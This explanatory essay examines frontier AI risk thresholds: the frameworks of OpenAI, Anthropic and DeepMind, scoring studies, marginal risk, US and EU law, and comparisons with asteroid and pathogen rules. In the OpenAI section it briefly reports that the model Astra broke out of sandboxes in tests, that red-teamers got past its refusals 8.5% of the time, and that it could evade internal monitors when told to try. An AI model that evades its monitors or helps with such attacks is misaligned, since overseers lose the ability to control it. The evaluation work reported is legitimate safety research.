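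A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, with warning levels set in advance, and can then bring in human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.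 In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews such results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
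|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, tightened security, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
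| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. This was cautious, much like comparing an upper bound on a risk with a limit instead of waiting for a best estimate.

The standard for release is much vaguer. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

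OpenAI did publish test results for the safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 requests would have an 83% chance of getting past the model at least once. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI also monitors use of the model and restricts access to its most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to try. No one can work out from these results how likely severe harm is.

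The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after announcing that Astra might already be Critical. Some training stopped, and smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI did not explain in these announcements when it considered the Critical standard to be specified, so it is hard to tell whether the company followed its own rule.

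### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating the work of large research teams

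The numbers in these thresholds measure ability or speed. For example, a model would cross the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also count if automation was a likely cause.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it gives no figure for that likelihood. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, and its 2025 version set no maximum probability either.

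Anthropic's earlier policies sounded stricter. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

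In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

The old promise was hard to enforce because Anthropic had never said what level of risk was acceptable. The new policy gives outsiders more to examine, because every three to six months Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. But a company that only has to explain its decision can accept a higher risk than one that has promised to stop.

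### Why companies test abilities instead

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold is the more principled tool because it limits the harm itself, while an ability is only a rough guide to harm. A model that is good at finding security flaws is much more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few trusted testers can use it. A risk threshold would reflect this difference and let companies replace a safeguard when a better one came along.

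Koessler and colleagues object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A model's abilities are easier to measure than its risks. The computing power used in training is easier still to measure, and a company can predict it before training starts, but it is an even rougher guide to danger than abilities are. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use computing power only to pick out models that need a closer look.

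They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Companies would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

To see how this might work, suppose that a regulator allows a model to cause at most one extra biological attack in 10,000 years, and that 50 people a year seriously try to use the model to make a weapon. The model raises each person's chance of success by u, and safeguards stop a share s of the attempts. The limit is then

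50 × u × (1 − s) ≤ 1 / 10,000

Without safeguards, the model would stay within the limit only if it raised each person's chance by at most 2 in a million, which is far too small a change for any practical test to detect. If tests suggest that it raises the chance by one percentage point, the safeguards have to stop 99.98% of attempts. This calculation gives a specific target for the safeguards, which the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not. But if 500 people try instead of 50, the target rises to 99.998%, and a guess about the number of would-be terrorists could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them, at least until the estimates improve.

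AI companies have moved somewhat towards this approach since 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but they could define those thresholds by a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, reports that the company now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the risk tiers it compares its models with still describe what a model can do.

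OpenAI has also called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a large training run of the kind OpenAI paused in 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says it is working towards full safety cases and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be difficult.

### How the frameworks compare with other industries

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave quotations and reasons for every score.

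| What they measured | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found on every criterion | 54% |
| Defining a risk tolerance | Below 25% for every company |

A risk tolerance is the highest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, but outsiders can only guess at it from the safeguards the company chooses.

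The exact percentages call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, led the work on the ideal framework they used as a standard. They scored companies' written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy they scored. But the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check by looking for a number in the companies' frameworks.

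The scores also suggest that estimating risk is a harder problem than governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75% in that category, where the median was 20%. Doing the same for analysing and evaluating risk would give only 39%. Companies could fix much of their governance by copying each other, but none has a good method for estimating risk. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that estimation is the main obstacle.

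In an April 2026 review of the open problems, Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose systems. A risk assessment normally starts from a product's intended use, which is difficult for a frontier model because people can use it for almost anything. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies have not done what everyone agrees they should. They do not propose solutions, but the distinction helps in finding them. More research might make it possible to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, whereas a company that has not said who can veto a release only needs to decide and write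 it down.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds compared with a chosen baseline. The idea is reasonable in itself, because withdrawing a model that provides only information already available in a library would not make anyone much safer.

Marginal risk is a misleading measure when companies use each other as the baseline. Suppose that ten companies offer equally capable models, that a terrorist needs only one of them, and that together the models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce that chance, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero while the total remained 1%.

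Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 1 in 100,000, and a company may release a new model if it raises that risk by no more than a fifth compared with the previous model.

| Models released | Yearly risk if each one uses the full allowance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 13 | About 1 in 9,300 |
| 26 | About 1 in 870 |
| 40 | About 1 in 70 |

The thirteenth model takes the risk past HSE's limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, although that model adds less than 2 in 100,000. At 20 models a year, the risk reaches 1 in 70 after two years without anyone breaking the rule. Any fixed percentage would eventually take the risk past any ceiling, though a smaller percentage would take longer.

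A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. The fortieth model in the example would be compared with the starting point, and its risk would be nearly 1,500 times higher.

OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk", whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

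The last condition limits the damage, because two companies with the same clause would each have to stay above the other and so could not keep undercutting each other. But both could fall to just above the standard of the least careful company in the industry, which may have no policy at all. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

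Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises that if it clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

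### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to set a risk threshold. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs must define in advance how it will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. It normally uses measurable tiers based on a model's abilities, and may add risk estimates. It must also allow a safety margin, and may not go ahead if it finds a risk unacceptable. But the company chooses the tiers, and the Code sets no maximum probability.

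American state laws define the size of a catastrophe more precisely. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's proposed limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which California's law lacks. The law instead relies on the word "material", much as the US policy on pathogen research relies on "non-trivial", and neither word makes clear whether a 1 in 1,000 chance would qualify.

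New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same general approach, defining catastrophe by deaths or damage and setting no permitted probability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 used a figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

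These laws make companies' own frameworks more important. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A company that promised to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 could be taken to court over its estimate, while one that promised to reduce risk "sufficiently" would be much harder to sue.

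The legal definitions also cover much smaller disasters than some companies' own policies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with harm to thousands of people, so the company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to cover the lower legal standard. Covering smaller disasters is useful for public safety, but the state laws put an incident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction. An F-N curve would require extinction to be much less likely.

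### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the US government the power to block risky training. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A company that builds a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

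This would take the final decision away from the company that profits from it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported part of the idea by asking for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies shape rules for their own benefit, often by making it expensive for others to compete. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion by selling shares, so it could afford requirements that might ruin a smaller company. This is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details and to apply the rules only to the most capable models. It is a weaker reason to deny the government any power to block training, because Anthropic builds some of those models and could be blocked too.

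A harder question is how officials would decide what is risky enough to block. Under Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, they would in practice have to block every highly capable system. With no limit, companies could not predict the decision, and officials could change their standards under political pressure. Capability thresholds might help them decide which training runs to examine, but officials would still need a rule for when the safeguards are good enough. A 90-day waiting period gives researchers time to look for problems, but it does not provide that rule, because the wait is the same length whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

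### Compared with asteroids and pathogens

| | Who sets the threshold | Whether outsiders can check | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | International groups of astronomers and space agencies | Yes, three centres calculate the probability separately | A notice to governments at 1%, and planning for a possible mission |
| US pathogen research | The federal government | Partly, through an independent review body | A ban on federal funding |
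| Frontier AI | Mostly the companies | Partly, mainly when a company gives access | Extra safeguards, after which the company may release the model |

An AI company has more to gain from a lenient threshold than an astronomer does. IAWN has no product to sell, and its choice of threshold does not change an asteroid's path. This is a reason to let regulators set the limits for AI, as Koessler and colleagues prefer.

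Outside checks on AI are improving. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. But its policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In asteroid defence, another centre can repeat the whole calculation from shared observations without NASA's permission, whereas someone who doubts OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's safeguards cannot repeat all of its tests without OpenAI's help.

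The consequences of crossing a threshold differ even more. A US laboratory whose planned experiment falls under the 2026 ban cannot get federal money by promising better containment, because the ban depends on what the experiment is likely to produce. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had crossed the company's Critical threshold, because it judged the safeguards good enough. The pathogen rule can therefore stop a careful laboratory from doing an experiment it could do safely. The AI rule avoids that problem, but how well it protects the public depends on how well the company judges its own safeguards.
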